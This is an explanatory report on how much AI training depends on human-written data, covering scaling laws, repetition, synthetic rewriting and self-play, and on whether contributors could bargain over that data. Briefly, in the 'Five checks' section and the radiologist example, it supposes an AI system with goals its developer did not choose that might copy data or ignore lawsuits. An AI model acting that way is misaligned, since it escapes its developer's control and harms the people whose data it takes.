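# Whether AI capabilities depend on human data, and whether that gives people leverage

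## What people supply to AI systems, and five checks before calling it leverage

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get their abilities from examples rather than from rules of English or arithmetic that someone wrote into them. Engineers build a program with billions of adjustable numbers, feed it a very large body of material, and run a procedure that gradually changes the numbers until the program's output resembles the material. Most of that material comes, directly or indirectly, from people. It is usually called human data, which means anything people produce that goes into building or testing an AI system, from a recipe blog to an expert's verdict on a legal memo. A contributor is a person whose data goes in, whether or not anyone paid or asked. A developer is the company or laboratory that trains the model.

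Some people are hopeful that because AI needs people now, it will go on needing them, and that people can therefore bargain with the companies that build it, or one day with the AI systems themselves. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines data leverage as the power "derived from computing technologies' dependence on human-generated data". But dependence alone doesn't guarantee that power, because a developer can depend completely on something that nobody is in a position to withhold. It is more useful to define leverage strictly, as the ability to get something from another party because withholding what you supply would harm that party more than giving way.

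### The stages of training

Commercial developers disclose little about their data. For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic (2026) describes the whole collection in one sentence. By contrast, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, released a family of models together with the data from every stage, so anyone can see who supplied what. Olmo 3 is small and well behind the commercial leaders, but it went through the usual training stages. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical handbook, summarizes these in lay terms by saying that the first stage gives a model knowledge, demonstrations give it form, ratings give it taste, and reinforcement learning gives it judgment.

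The first and largest stage is pretraining. The model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Training then adjusts the model's numbers to make the right token slightly more likely, and repeats this across trillions of tokens. Olmo 3 trained on a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 76% came from web pages, 14% from academic documents, 7% from program code, and the rest from mathematical pages, scientific papers and Wikipedia. The team started with 252.6 billion web documents, removed spam, non-English pages and duplicates to leave 9.7 billion, and used 3.15 billion of those in the final mix. A person with a thousand pages in the mix supplied about one three-millionth of its web documents.

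Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else on command. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) adds that such a model tends to reproduce the patterns in its training text, including harmful ones. Olmo 3 then went through a much shorter training stage of 100 billion tokens, with an emphasis on mathematics, code and worked reasoning. More than half of those tokens were synthetic, meaning that a model wrote them. Much of that synthetic text was still based on human writing. For example, one dataset consists of question-and-answer cards made from Reddit posts.

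Post-training makes the model useful, and it usually begins with demonstrations, which pair requests with good answers for the model to imitate. Developers have long paid people to write these answers. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Claude 4's documentation, which lists data from labelling services and paid contractors. For Olmo 3, people supplied many of the requests and other models wrote the answers. Its 2.25 million demonstrations include about 76,000 requests from real users' chats with a chatbot.

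Next, people supply ratings by comparing two or more answers to the same request and saying which they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the main model towards answers that score well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that developers usually repeat this process because they keep revising the preference data and the policies behind it. The step does not always need human raters. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length, the team paired an answer from a large model with one from a much smaller model and counted the large model's answer as better. According to *What Broke & Why*, developers often skip ratings altogether where a program can check the result.

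In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a verifier decides which attempts succeeded, and training strengthens whatever produced the successes. A verifier can be a program, a rule or a person. At this stage, people supply the tasks and the means of checking them. Olmo 3's reasoning version used about 105,000 tasks. For mathematics, a program compared the model's answer with a known one; for code, it ran a set of tests; for open-ended chat, another model scored the response between 0 and 1. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), the two main substitutes where no automatic check exists are written grading rules, called rubrics, and preferences between pairs of answers.

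Reinforcement learning depends on the earlier stages because it "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes", as *What Broke & Why* puts it. The paper describes a case where a few hundred well-formed demonstrations were enough to get some attempts past the verifier. A small human input can therefore matter a good deal if it comes at the right point, and its importance won't show up in a token count.

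Developers also need tests the model hasn't seen, because its score on familiar material reveals little about its ability. People wrote most of the well-known tests, often to assess other people. Olmo 3's developers tested it on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, and removed training examples that shared too much wording with test questions. A published test can end up in the training text of later models, in which case someone has to write a new one.

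People also supply data as a by-product of using chatbots. Their conversations contain real requests and sometimes the user's judgment of the reply. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists chats and coding sessions from users who allow it, as well as data from employees' use of internal models. More users now count as allowing it, because since September 2025 Claude.ai may train on a user's conversations unless the user switches the setting off. Before that, users had to switch it on (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*).

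The other is the recording of people at work. Finished documents don't show how people made them, and a model that operates a computer needs to learn about menus, clicks and shortcuts. In April 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook, introduced software that logs employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and takes occasional screenshots, according to Computing's *‘Very dystopian’: Meta to track employee keystrokes to train AI systems*. By September Meta had suspended the programme, after staff protests and an internal leak of the recorded data, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Because the protests and the leak both put pressure on Meta, the suspension alone is poor evidence of what the protests achieved.

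### Stock, flow and three kinds of shortage

The stock is the human data that developers already hold, and the flow is the new human data they still have to obtain. Anthropic's summary of training content for Claude Opus 5, which follows the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), covers both. The company reports more than ten trillion tokens of text, some of it from physical texts it acquired. It also reports that a crawler, a program that collects web pages, gathered material from March 2024 until July 2026, the month of the model's release, and that material is now part of the stock.

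How far a developer can rely on data it already has depends on the kind of data. An algebra textbook from 1990 is still useful for teaching algebra, but older data contains nothing about a programming library released last month. Ratings of an old model's mistakes may also be of little help with a new model that makes different ones.

Vincent and colleagues describe a data strike as a joint refusal to supply data. Contributors can withhold new data, which cuts the flow, or delete old data, which reduces the stock. Deletion works only to the extent that the law can make a company retrain or delete models that have already learned from the data. A person who stops using a service but leaves the account open cuts the flow without reducing the stock.

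A developer can also run short of data in more than one way. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) forecasts that data shortages will slow rapid AI self-improvement without stopping it. It sorts these shortages using a division it credits to Herbie Bradley.

- **Quantity** means more of the same, such as more encyclopedia articles. Olmo 3 shows what this shortage looks like in practice: the team had 137 billion tokens of suitable code and wanted 409 billion in its mix, so on average it used each token about three times.
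- **Quality** means better examples of a skill that the data already covers. Expert step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems fall under this heading, and so does throwing out bad examples.
- **Coverage** means skills and knowledge that the data lacks. A developer may have thousands of finished financial spreadsheets and no record of an analyst building one.

Different people can fill each shortage. Almost anyone who writes can add to quantity, so any one writer is easy to do without. Improving quality usually takes experts. Filling gaps in coverage may depend on a small group with tacit knowledge, which they use but have not written down. Such a group has at least some basis for bargaining.

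### Five checks

Between "people supply this" and "people have leverage" lie five questions.

1. **Does the other party need the input now?** That a developer used some data does not show that the data helped. The thing to find out is what gets worse without it. For a single contributor the relevant figure is marginal value, which is what the developer loses when one contribution goes and all the others stay. It can be close to zero even when the whole collection is indispensable.

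2. **Can something else replace it?** Candidates include other people, repeated or rewritten text, synthetic data and automatic verifiers. A substitute can be worse than the original and still do, if it is cheap enough. Nor does it have to be free of human influence. The models that wrote Olmo 3's demonstrations had themselves learned from human text, but that text was already in the stock, and its writers had no say in the matter.

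3. **Will the need last?** Many inputs are wanted once. Developers may also raise sample efficiency, so that a model learns the same skill from fewer examples. A need that will be gone in two years can support a bargain today, but a poor one for anybody hoping to live on it.

4. **Can the people who hold it withhold it?** Those who produce data often do not control it. An employer may own it, or it may sit on a public web page. Contributors may not even know that they are contributors: AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, from August 2026, found no developer that named the specific websites it crawls. And where marginal value is low, withholding works only if many people do it together.

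5. **Would the other party rather deal than take, wait or do without?** This is a question about its outside option, what it gets if no agreement is reached. A formal theory of bargaining makes the point exact, but the rough version is that nobody pays more to settle than it costs to walk away.

A "no" to the first question means people have no leverage, and so does a "yes" to the second if the substitute is as good and as cheap. A "no" to the third means any leverage is temporary. The last two questions determine whether people who meet a real and lasting need can gain anything from it.

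The fifth answer also depends on whom people are bargaining with. A developer has customers, rivals and investors, so delay costs it money, and a court can order it to pay. People might instead be bargaining with an AI system that pursues goals its developer did not choose. Such a system has already been trained and can keep running without any more human text. It would want human data only if its goals required it to learn something more, and it might have no customers to please in the meantime. Electricity or hardware repairs could matter far more to it than data, and lawsuits and bad publicity might not deter it at all. Evidence that a company would rather make a deal is therefore weak evidence that such a system would.

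### Forty radiologists

In a hypothetical case, a developer is building a program to find small lung tumours on scans, and it asks the 40 radiologists at a large hospital to outline the tumours on 50,000 images. The hospital's archive holds years of written reports, but these mention tumours without marking their edges, and the trial program misses many tumours because it lacks outlines to learn from. The developer therefore needs the outlines to fill a gap in its data's coverage.

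The developer can replace much of the radiologists' work. An existing model can draft outlines, and later biopsies show which suspicious spots were cancer. If the drafts are good enough for 45,000 of the 50,000 images, radiologists elsewhere could outline the 5,000 hard ones that remain. The developer adds these to its collection and then wants perhaps 500 new ones a year, to keep up with new scanners and to test the program on new patients.

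Withholding is hard for the radiologists. If one refuses, the other 39 may still agree. All 40 could refuse together if their contracts permit it, but they can't stop writing ordinary reports, because patients need them. In this case, the hospital also owns the archive and can license it over their objections.

Now suppose that moving to a second hospital would cost the developer an extra $400,000 in fees and delay. Acting together, the 40 radiologists could hold out for almost that much, or nearly $10,000 each. If they ask for half the profits, the developer will move. If the second hospital's radiologists also refuse, the most the group could get rises to what the developer would lose by taking its next-best option, which might be to sell a worse program or drop the project.

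If an AI system with its own aims took the developer's place, the $400,000 would no longer be the upper limit. The system might have no use for tumour outlines. If it did want them, it might copy the archive or wait ten years for a better way to learn. But if the archive were locked and the system needed the outlines urgently, the radiologists would have something to sell.

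## How to measure what fresh human writing is worth to a model

The radiologists could hold out for no more than the developer would lose if they refused. With pretraining text, researchers can measure that loss by experiment. They train many models that differ only in size and amount of training text, score each one on text it hasn't seen, and fit a formula to the scores. They can then use the formula to calculate how much worse a model would do with less text. Further experiments show how much of that damage a developer can undo by repeating the remaining text or having a model rewrite it.

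### The Chinchilla law

Researchers call the score the loss. At each point in the unseen text, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so lower is better. A loss of 2.7 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 7%.

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published what became the standard formula for predicting loss. It goes by the name of Chinchilla, a model they trained to test it:

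$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. $D$ is the number of fresh tokens, which come from text that the model has not seen and that does not derive from text it has seen. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose next. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the loss added by the model's limited size, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the loss added by the limited amount of text. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast these two terms shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

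Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens of text takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed computing budget has to trade model size against the amount of text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that about 20 tokens per parameter gave the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. Many developers now use far more tokens per parameter, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run.

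The constants depend on the text and the training method. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) estimates them on text from the Olmo 3 collection as $E$ = 1.35, $A$ = 205, $B$ = 16,597, α = 0.283 and β = 0.435. For a 600-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens, the three terms are 1.35, 0.67 and 0.68, which add up to a loss of about 2.7.

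If the people who wrote 1% of those 12 billion tokens withdraw them, the data penalty rises by 0.003, which no user would notice. If the writers of half the tokens withdraw them together, the penalty rises by 0.24. The second withdrawal is fifty times as large as the first but raises the penalty by more than fifty times as much, because each withdrawal does more harm when the others have already happened. A single group's marginal value therefore understates what many groups could do jointly. The calculation assumes that the missing half is random. If every mathematician withdrew instead, the formula would not usefully predict the result, because it treats all tokens as alike.

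### The 2024 forecast and the 2026 token counts

Developers can't add fresh text forever. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They gave an 80% chance that developers would start using all of it between 2026 and 2032. They calculated that the date would move up to 2025 if developers found it profitable to train small models on a hundred times the usual amount of text.

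The figure of 300 trillion tokens excludes text too poor to train on and accounts for the benefit of training on good text several times. In 2022, the same group estimated that there were only about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and expected developers to exhaust them by 2024. Two findings raised the estimate. Carefully filtered web pages worked as well as books and scientific papers, which multiplied the stock by about five, and models could benefit from several passes over the same text, which multiplied it by another two to five. The estimated stock grew greatly in two years, even though people hadn't written much more, because the amount of usable text depends on what developers have learned to do with it.

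The forecast period has now begun, and the largest training runs on record are well short of the limit. The Chinese developer DeepSeek pretrained both of its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives 33 trillion for the larger one. That is 11% of the central estimate and a third of the lower bound. Other developers disclosed less:

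- *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, used 22 trillion tokens for its smaller members and about 15 trillion for its largest.
- *Motif 3* (2026) used 12.5 trillion. Its developers split text into unusually long tokens, and the same text would come to more than 15 trillion under the other systems they compared.
- The model in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) used about 8.2 trillion.

For comparison, *Kimi K2* (2025) used 15.5 trillion tokens in the middle of 2025.

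These counts also overstate how much human text went in. About 10 trillion of the tokens in *K2-Horizon* are synthetic. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) counts 58.5 billion tokens of worked coding examples as 351 billion in its total because the developers trained on them six times.

It is too early to call the forecast wrong. The companies with the strongest models publish very little, and Anthropic's figure of "more than ten trillion" tokens is only a lower bound. If the largest disclosed training run doubled in size every year, it would reach 100 trillion tokens in under two years and 300 trillion in a little over three, well within the forecast's range.

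Villalobos and colleagues' treatment of synthetic data has aged badly. They left it out of their estimated stock because, in 2024, it had reliably helped only in narrow fields such as mathematics and coding. They expected developers to work on it as text grew scarce, but developers adopted it on a huge scale while most of the estimated stock was still unused. For someone hoping to bargain over text, the quality of the substitutes therefore matters more than the date when the text runs out.

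### How far repetition can stretch a text

The simplest substitute for new text is another pass over the old. Qin and colleagues call the additional tokens derived tokens, whether they come from repeating text or from rewriting it. Their law keeps the Chinchilla formula but changes the amount of data in it:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D + \eta D')^{\beta}}$$

$D'$ is the number of derived tokens and η is the discount factor applied to them. A derived token is as good as a fresh one if η is 1 and worthless if η is 0. To find η, the team trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion fresh tokens and up to 120 billion derived ones, then worked out how much fresh text would have produced the same loss.

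The discount gets steeper as the repeats pile up. With $r = D'/D$, which for repetition is just the number of extra passes, the curve that fitted was

$$\eta = \frac{R^*}{r}\left(1 - e^{-r/R^*}\right)$$

For small $r$ this is close to 1. As $r$ grows, the total gain η$r$ levels off at $R^*$. However long the developer keeps going, derived tokens can never be worth more than $R^*$ times the fresh text. The ceiling itself depends on the model's size and on how much fresh text there is per parameter:

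$$R^* = K\left(\frac{D}{N}\right)^{\rho} N^{\sigma}$$

For repetition, the team estimated ln $K$ = 10.93, ρ = −0.42 and σ = −0.41. At 20 tokens per parameter and 600 million parameters, ln $R^*$ = 10.93 − 0.42 × ln 20 − 0.41 × ln 600,000,000 = 10.93 − 1.26 − 8.29 = 1.38, so $R^*$ is about 4.0. The same formula gives much lower ceilings for larger models.

| Parameters | Fresh tokens | $R^*$ | Value of one extra pass, compared with fresh text | Most that fresh text and repeats can be worth together |
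|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 4.0 | 88% | 60 billion tokens |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 1.5 | 72% | 340 billion tokens |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.6 | 47% | 2.2 trillion tokens |

Only the top row lies within the range of the experiments, which stop at 600 million parameters. The team checked whether a law fitted to its two smallest model sizes could predict results for the largest, a twentyfold jump, and the errors grew but stayed moderate. The bottom row requires a jump of more than a hundredfold.

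If the table is roughly right, a data strike would affect the two models very differently. If the 600-million-parameter model loses a random half of its 12 billion tokens, the developer can get back to the original loss by going over the remaining 6 billion about 1.1 extra times. That means processing 12.6 billion tokens in total, which takes about 5% more computing. If the 70-billion-parameter model loses a random half of its 1.4 trillion tokens, repetition can't fully make up for the loss of data. Under the same law, the remaining 700 billion tokens can never be worth more than about 1.2 trillion, however often the developer repeats them.

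That comparison slightly understates the strike's effect, since a developer with all its text could have repeated it too. With unlimited repetition in both cases, losing half the text raises the small model's loss by about 0.07, compared with 0.24 without any repetition, so repetition removes most of the missing text's value but not all of it.

Other experiments support the idea that data scarcity hurts large models more. In the original Chinchilla formula, the gap in loss between training on a small collection and a large one is the same for models of every size. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* by training models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters repeatedly on 100 million to 400 million tokens. The gap grew with model size. They proposed a law that links the penalty for a small model to the penalty for a small collection, and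 it predicted their results substantially better than the Chinchilla formula.

Developers can, however, usefully repeat specialised text more times than the table suggests. Work from 2023 gave them a rule of thumb that about four passes over a collection are nearly as good as fresh text. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, studied the more common case where only part of the collection is scarce. They trained more than 2,000 models on mixtures such as a little German with unlimited English. The best number of passes over the scarce part rose to between 15 and 20, because the steady supply of other text kept the models from memorising the scarce text. So the writers of a small body of specialist text can't assume that a developer will soon need more of it, although adding more unique German still lowered the loss predictably.

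Sedova and colleagues also compared repeating the best web pages with accepting slightly worse ones. After 30 billion tokens of training, a mixture that drew on the top 10% of pages reached a lower loss (2.33) than one that drew on the top 1% (2.80). A developer that loses access to the best writing may do better by training on a larger amount of good writing than by repeating what remains of the best many times.

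### Getting more out of the same text

$R^*$ is a ceiling for one way of training, and developers can change how they train. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get from 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited computing. Their baseline already repeated the text and tried larger models, but both eventually made the loss worse because the models memorised their training text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text.

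They improved on the baseline by raising weight decay to as much as 30 times its usual strength, and by training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Weight decay pulls a model's parameters towards zero, which discourages memorising. They estimated that the baseline would need 5.17 times as much text to match infinitely many, infinitely large models trained this way. To match the best group they actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, it would need 3.75 times as much.

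The figure of 5.17 compares two methods that both repeat text, while $R^*$ compares repeated text with fresh text, so 5.17 isn't an alternative estimate of $R^*$. It shows that a better method can raise the ceiling. Xu and colleagues got a further gain by also training the model on copies of the text with random words hidden, which they estimated was equivalent to having 1.3 times as much unique text.

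The savings can be large for particular skills too. Kim and colleagues used their methods to train an existing model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Eight models trained this way, averaged together, scored 40.6% on three mathematics tests. A single model trained in the usual way on all 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%.

The general pretraining results come from tiny collections of text. The largest had 1.6 billion tokens, and DeepSeek used about 20,000 times as many. The team predicts by extrapolation that the advantage will persist at larger sizes, but warns that its estimates are noisy. Its estimate of β is 0.23 to 0.24, about half of Qin and Hamidieh's. With an exponent that low, halving the text increases the data penalty by 18%, compared with 35% in the earlier calculation, so a single fit isn't enough to establish what a token is worth.

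Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing that developers put into pretraining grows fourfold. Each year this continues, methods that use extra computing to reduce the need for text become more attractive, which is a reason to expect more of this work.

### Model collapse

A model can also write new training text, which avoids the problem of memorising the same sentences. The best-known objection to training on such text is model collapse, in which models deteriorate as they learn from the output of earlier models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the idea famous in 2024 with experiments that trained each generation of a model on text from the generation before, which replaced the previous data. The models got worse, and rare content disappeared first.

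A simpler case shows why. Suppose the "model" is an estimate of the average height in a town, where heights have a standard deviation of 10 cm. The first generation measures 100 people, which gives a typical error of 1 cm. Each later generation instead uses 100 heights drawn at random around the previous generation's estimate, so it keeps the old error and adds one of its own. Because the squares of independent errors add up, the typical error after 25 generations is √25, or 5 cm, and it keeps growing without limit.

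Random sampling can leave out rare things entirely. If a dialect word occurs in one document in a thousand, a random sample of a thousand documents will miss it 37% of the time. A model trained on a sample without the word can't learn it, and neither can a model trained only on the first model's output.

The one change Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues made, also in 2024, was to keep the original data and add each generation's output to it. In the example, the second batch of heights then makes up half of the data, the third makes up a third, and so on. The squared errors now add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which stays below 1.65, so the typical error stays below 1.3 cm after any number of generations. The dialect word also stays in the data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for a simple statistical model and found the same pattern in experiments with language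 models.

The second arrangement is much closer to what developers do. They sometimes delete human text, but they don't throw it all out and train the next model only on the last one's output. According to *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, OpenAI says it deleted the original training data for GPT-3, an early language model, to avoid lawsuits over books. The model collapse experiments show that a developer should keep its existing stock of human writing. They don't show that AI will always need a flow of fresh human writing, though people sometimes cite model collapse as proof of that.

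Although the error in the height example is bounded, the synthetic data never helps. Later work found that it can. Kim and colleagues trained a model of 300 million parameters, had it generate text, and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the real and generated text. The new model clearly outperformed the first and did about as well as they had predicted for an infinitely large model trained on the real text alone. They also point out that the comparisons in Gerstgrasser's study did not hold computing or data equal, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

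Loss of variety remains a practical problem. *K2-Horizon* reports that at trillions of tokens, synthetic data easily falls into a few repetitive patterns, and that diversity was the main constraint on the data its developers made. The developers tolerated mistakes. They did not check most of the mathematical solutions against known answers or run the generated code, because discarding everything they couldn't verify would have reduced variety.

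Developers also have to watch for synthetic text they didn't add deliberately. According to The Decoder, DeepSeek filtered mass-produced and templated pages out of its web data. Some researchers who want human text use pages from before 2023, when chatbots were still new. Those pages work for subjects like algebra, but they don't cover recent events.

### Rewriting, and why two studies seem to disagree

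Most synthetic pretraining text starts from a human document. For example, a model turns a web page about volcanoes into questions and answers, and the developer trains on both versions. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this rewriting a developer should do.

In their main experiment, natural text was plentiful. They used educational web pages that SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters, had rewritten as mathematical explanations, tables, tutorials or lists of questions. They trained models on mixtures ranging from no rewritten text to only rewritten text, and included the rewriting in the computing budget. The best share of rewritten text rose with the budget, from under 10% in the smallest runs to 32% at $10^{22}$ operations.

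They had predicted that 32% from much smaller runs, and then tested it by training a model with 22 billion parameters on 76 billion tokens. They scored it in bits per byte, another form of loss, averaged over 16 sources of text:

| Training text | Bits per byte (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| All natural | 1.061 |
| 32% rewritten | 0.983 |
| 50% rewritten | 0.988 |
| All rewritten | 1.052 |
| The rewriter itself | 0.972 |

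The new model beat its rewriter on 10 of the 16 sources, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute. This is good evidence that a model can learn from a rewriter and surpass it in some areas. But the model trained only on natural text already beat the rewriter on 6 sources, so rewriting accounts for only 4 of the 10. The rewriter was also the chat version of SmolLM2, which predicts ordinary text less well than the version before chat training, and the new model beat that earlier version on only 3 sources.

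Qin and colleagues had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that paraphrasing stops working from about 7 billion parameters. Their fitted ceiling for paraphrasing falls much faster with model size than the one for repetition. At 20 tokens per parameter, it is about 0.7 for a model of 600 million parameters and 0.03 for one of 7 billion. However, paraphrasing helped a model three times the size of the larger one.

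The choice of rewriter doesn't explain the difference, because both teams used SmolLM2 for these experiments and asked it for similar styles. The way they counted compute doesn't explain it either. Roberts and colleagues included the compute used for rewriting and Qin and colleagues didn't, which should have made rewriting look worse in the Roberts study, yet that study favoured it. When a small model rewrites text for a large one, the rewriting also adds little compute, less than 2% of what it takes to train the 22-billion-parameter model.

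Model size explains part of it. The claim about 7 billion parameters is an extrapolation from models less than a tenth as large, while the 22-billion-parameter model is an actual result. The two can still be compared. The 22-billion-parameter model was trained on about 52 billion natural tokens and 24 billion rewritten ones. Under the fitted law for paraphrasing, rewrites could add at most the equivalent of 9 billion natural tokens, so the mixture should have done worse than 76 billion natural tokens, but it did better.

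No choice of constants could have made the law predict that, because it caps η at 1, which means a rewritten token is at best as good as a fresh one. Whether this is reasonable depends on the test. Qin and colleagues scored their models on held-out documents from the same collection as the training text. Other documents from that collection resemble the test documents more closely than paraphrases do, so paraphrases start at a disadvantage. Roberts and colleagues, by contrast, trained on educational web pages and tested on 16 other sources, including social media and computer code.

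The scores for each source fit this explanation. Adding rewrites barely changed the score on a standard collection of English web pages, which went from 0.827 to 0.828. The score on program code improved from 1.106 to 0.694, which accounts for a third of the average improvement. Rewriting seems to be a poor way to get more of what a collection already has, though it works better for filling gaps. In the terms used earlier for data shortages, it helped coverage more than quantity.

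The gain from rewrites also depends on the quality of the original text. When Roberts and colleagues repeated some of the smaller runs with a stronger collection of web pages, the best share of rewrites fell to about 8% and the estimated gain shrank from 0.08 bits per byte to 0.006. Rewriting bad web pages may therefore be a weaker replacement for the people who write good ones than the main result suggests.

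A frontier developer faces a harder problem because it may have no better model to rewrite its text. Roberts and colleagues simulated this situation with a fixed collection of 5 billion tokens. For each model size up to 3 billion parameters, they trained a rewriter of that size on the collection, taught it to follow instructions, and had it rewrite the collection for the final model. At every size, training on a mixture of natural text and rewrites beat training on natural text alone. As the budget grew, the best share of rewrites for the largest model rose from 13% to 71%.

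Even there, the human text still helped. At the largest budget, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 1.264 when trained only on rewrites (lower is better). Training only on repeated natural text gave 1.241 if it stopped before the repeats did harm, and the best mixture of the two reached about 1.16. Qin and colleagues say they didn't test combinations of strategies.

Some of the gap may come from the training method. The models trained only on natural text began to get worse after three passes, while Kim and colleagues, using stronger weight decay, got their best results with 8 to 16 passes over a much smaller collection. Neither Roberts's team nor Qin's tested a model above 3 billion parameters that had run out of fresh text. Larger models in that situation matter most for bargaining with a leading developer, and for now people have to extrapolate from smaller ones.

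### Can a model add information to its own data?

All this can look impossible. A model knows only what was in its training data, the argument goes, so anything it writes must contain the same information or less. A theorem called the data processing inequality seems to prove it. If $X$ is the world, $Y$ is a collection of text about the world, and $Z$ is anything computed from that text without looking at the world again, then

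$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A model trained on $Y$ is a case of $Z$, and so is everything it writes.

The theorem is correct, but it applies only if no outside information gets in, and in practice some often does. When SmolLM2 rewrites a web page, it draws on what it learned from its own 11 trillion training tokens, which included much mathematics and code. At $10^{22}$ operations, Roberts and colleagues found that replacing all the natural text with rewrites improved the mathematics score from 1.33 to 0.80 (lower is better). Other people had written the added information, and it reached the new model through the rewriter. This is worse for those writers than repetition, because a developer can benefit from their work without ever holding a copy.

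The theorem also limits the information in a text, not how much of it a learner uses. A real model learns only part of what its data contains. In Roberts and colleagues' experiments with a limited collection, the only outside help was 7 million tokens of example rewrites from a stronger model, about 0.14% of the collection's size. Those examples probably carried too little new knowledge to explain the gains. It is more likely that the rewrites presented the same facts in forms that were easier to learn from.

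Gwern makes a broader version of this reply in *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*. An old model's output can be worth training on if someone selected it or corrected its mistakes, or if producing it took a great deal of computation.

Selection is the easiest contribution to measure. When someone picks the best of 1,024 answers, the choice adds at most 10 bits of information, because 2^10 is 1,024. Correction can add more, because a comment that points out an error in a model's answer gives the next model information that the answer did not contain.

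Data can also be valuable because of the computation that went into it, though this is less obvious. Gwern's example is Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, so someone with the rules and unlimited time could work out everything in a record of Stockfish's games. Nobody has unlimited time, but a model that trains on those games gets the results of an enormous calculation without having to do it. The same thing happens when a model tries a problem many times, picks its most reliable answer, and trains on that.

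I would therefore not rely too heavily on the word "information" here. For a person with something to sell, the source of the improvement matters more. Computation needs only chips and electricity, and reinforcement learning can use a program to do the selecting. If the selection or correction needs human judgement, the person who supplies it is a contributor and can refuse.

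## How to test whether a system can learn without people

If a program can distinguish good attempts from bad ones, a developer may not need people to select or correct anything. Researchers can test how far this holds with an ablation, in which they remove one input, retrain the system from scratch, and compare it with the original. If they remove human data, they should also record everything that people still supplied.

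Retraining from the beginning matters because an existing model's parameters still hold what it learned from demonstrations after the developer stops buying new ones. The list of inputs matters because names such as "zero" and "self-taught" usually refer to one missing input, and the others are easy to forget.

The list should also record when the system needed each input. Some systems need human text to start but can then improve without more of it. The developer of such a system depends on existing writing but has little reason to pay for new writing. If a system could start without any human text, even deleting all existing writing would not hurt its developer.

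### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind ran a similar test on the board game Go, removing human inputs one or two at a time. In Go, two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and compete for territory. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody had managed to write down good rules of thumb for such a subtle game, so a program had to learn from games.

DeepMind built the first AlphaGo by training a network to predict the moves in about 160,000 online games between strong human players, and then improved it by having it play against itself. People also designed features that described the board in terms of things a Go player would look for. A later version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one in March 2016.

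Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, removed both the human games and the hand-designed features. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely by self-play, which works as follows:

1. The network starts with random parameters. Given a position, it outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. At first, both are useless.
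2. Before each move, the program looks ahead through 1,600 simulated continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly or that have gone well so far, and it counts how often it tries each one. The counts usually point to better moves than the network's first guess.
3. The program plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training brings the network's move probabilities closer to the counts, and its estimate of the winner closer to the actual result.
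5. The improved network guides the next round of games, so the lookahead gets better too.

For each position, step 4 reduces the quantity

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

plus a small term that discourages memorising. Here $z$ is the result of the game (+1 for a win and −1 for a loss), $v$ is the network's estimate of that result, $\pi_a$ is the share of the lookahead spent on move $a$, and $p_a$ is the probability the network gave that move. If the network gave a corner move 10% and the lookahead spent 60% of its simulations on it, training pushes the 10% towards 60%.

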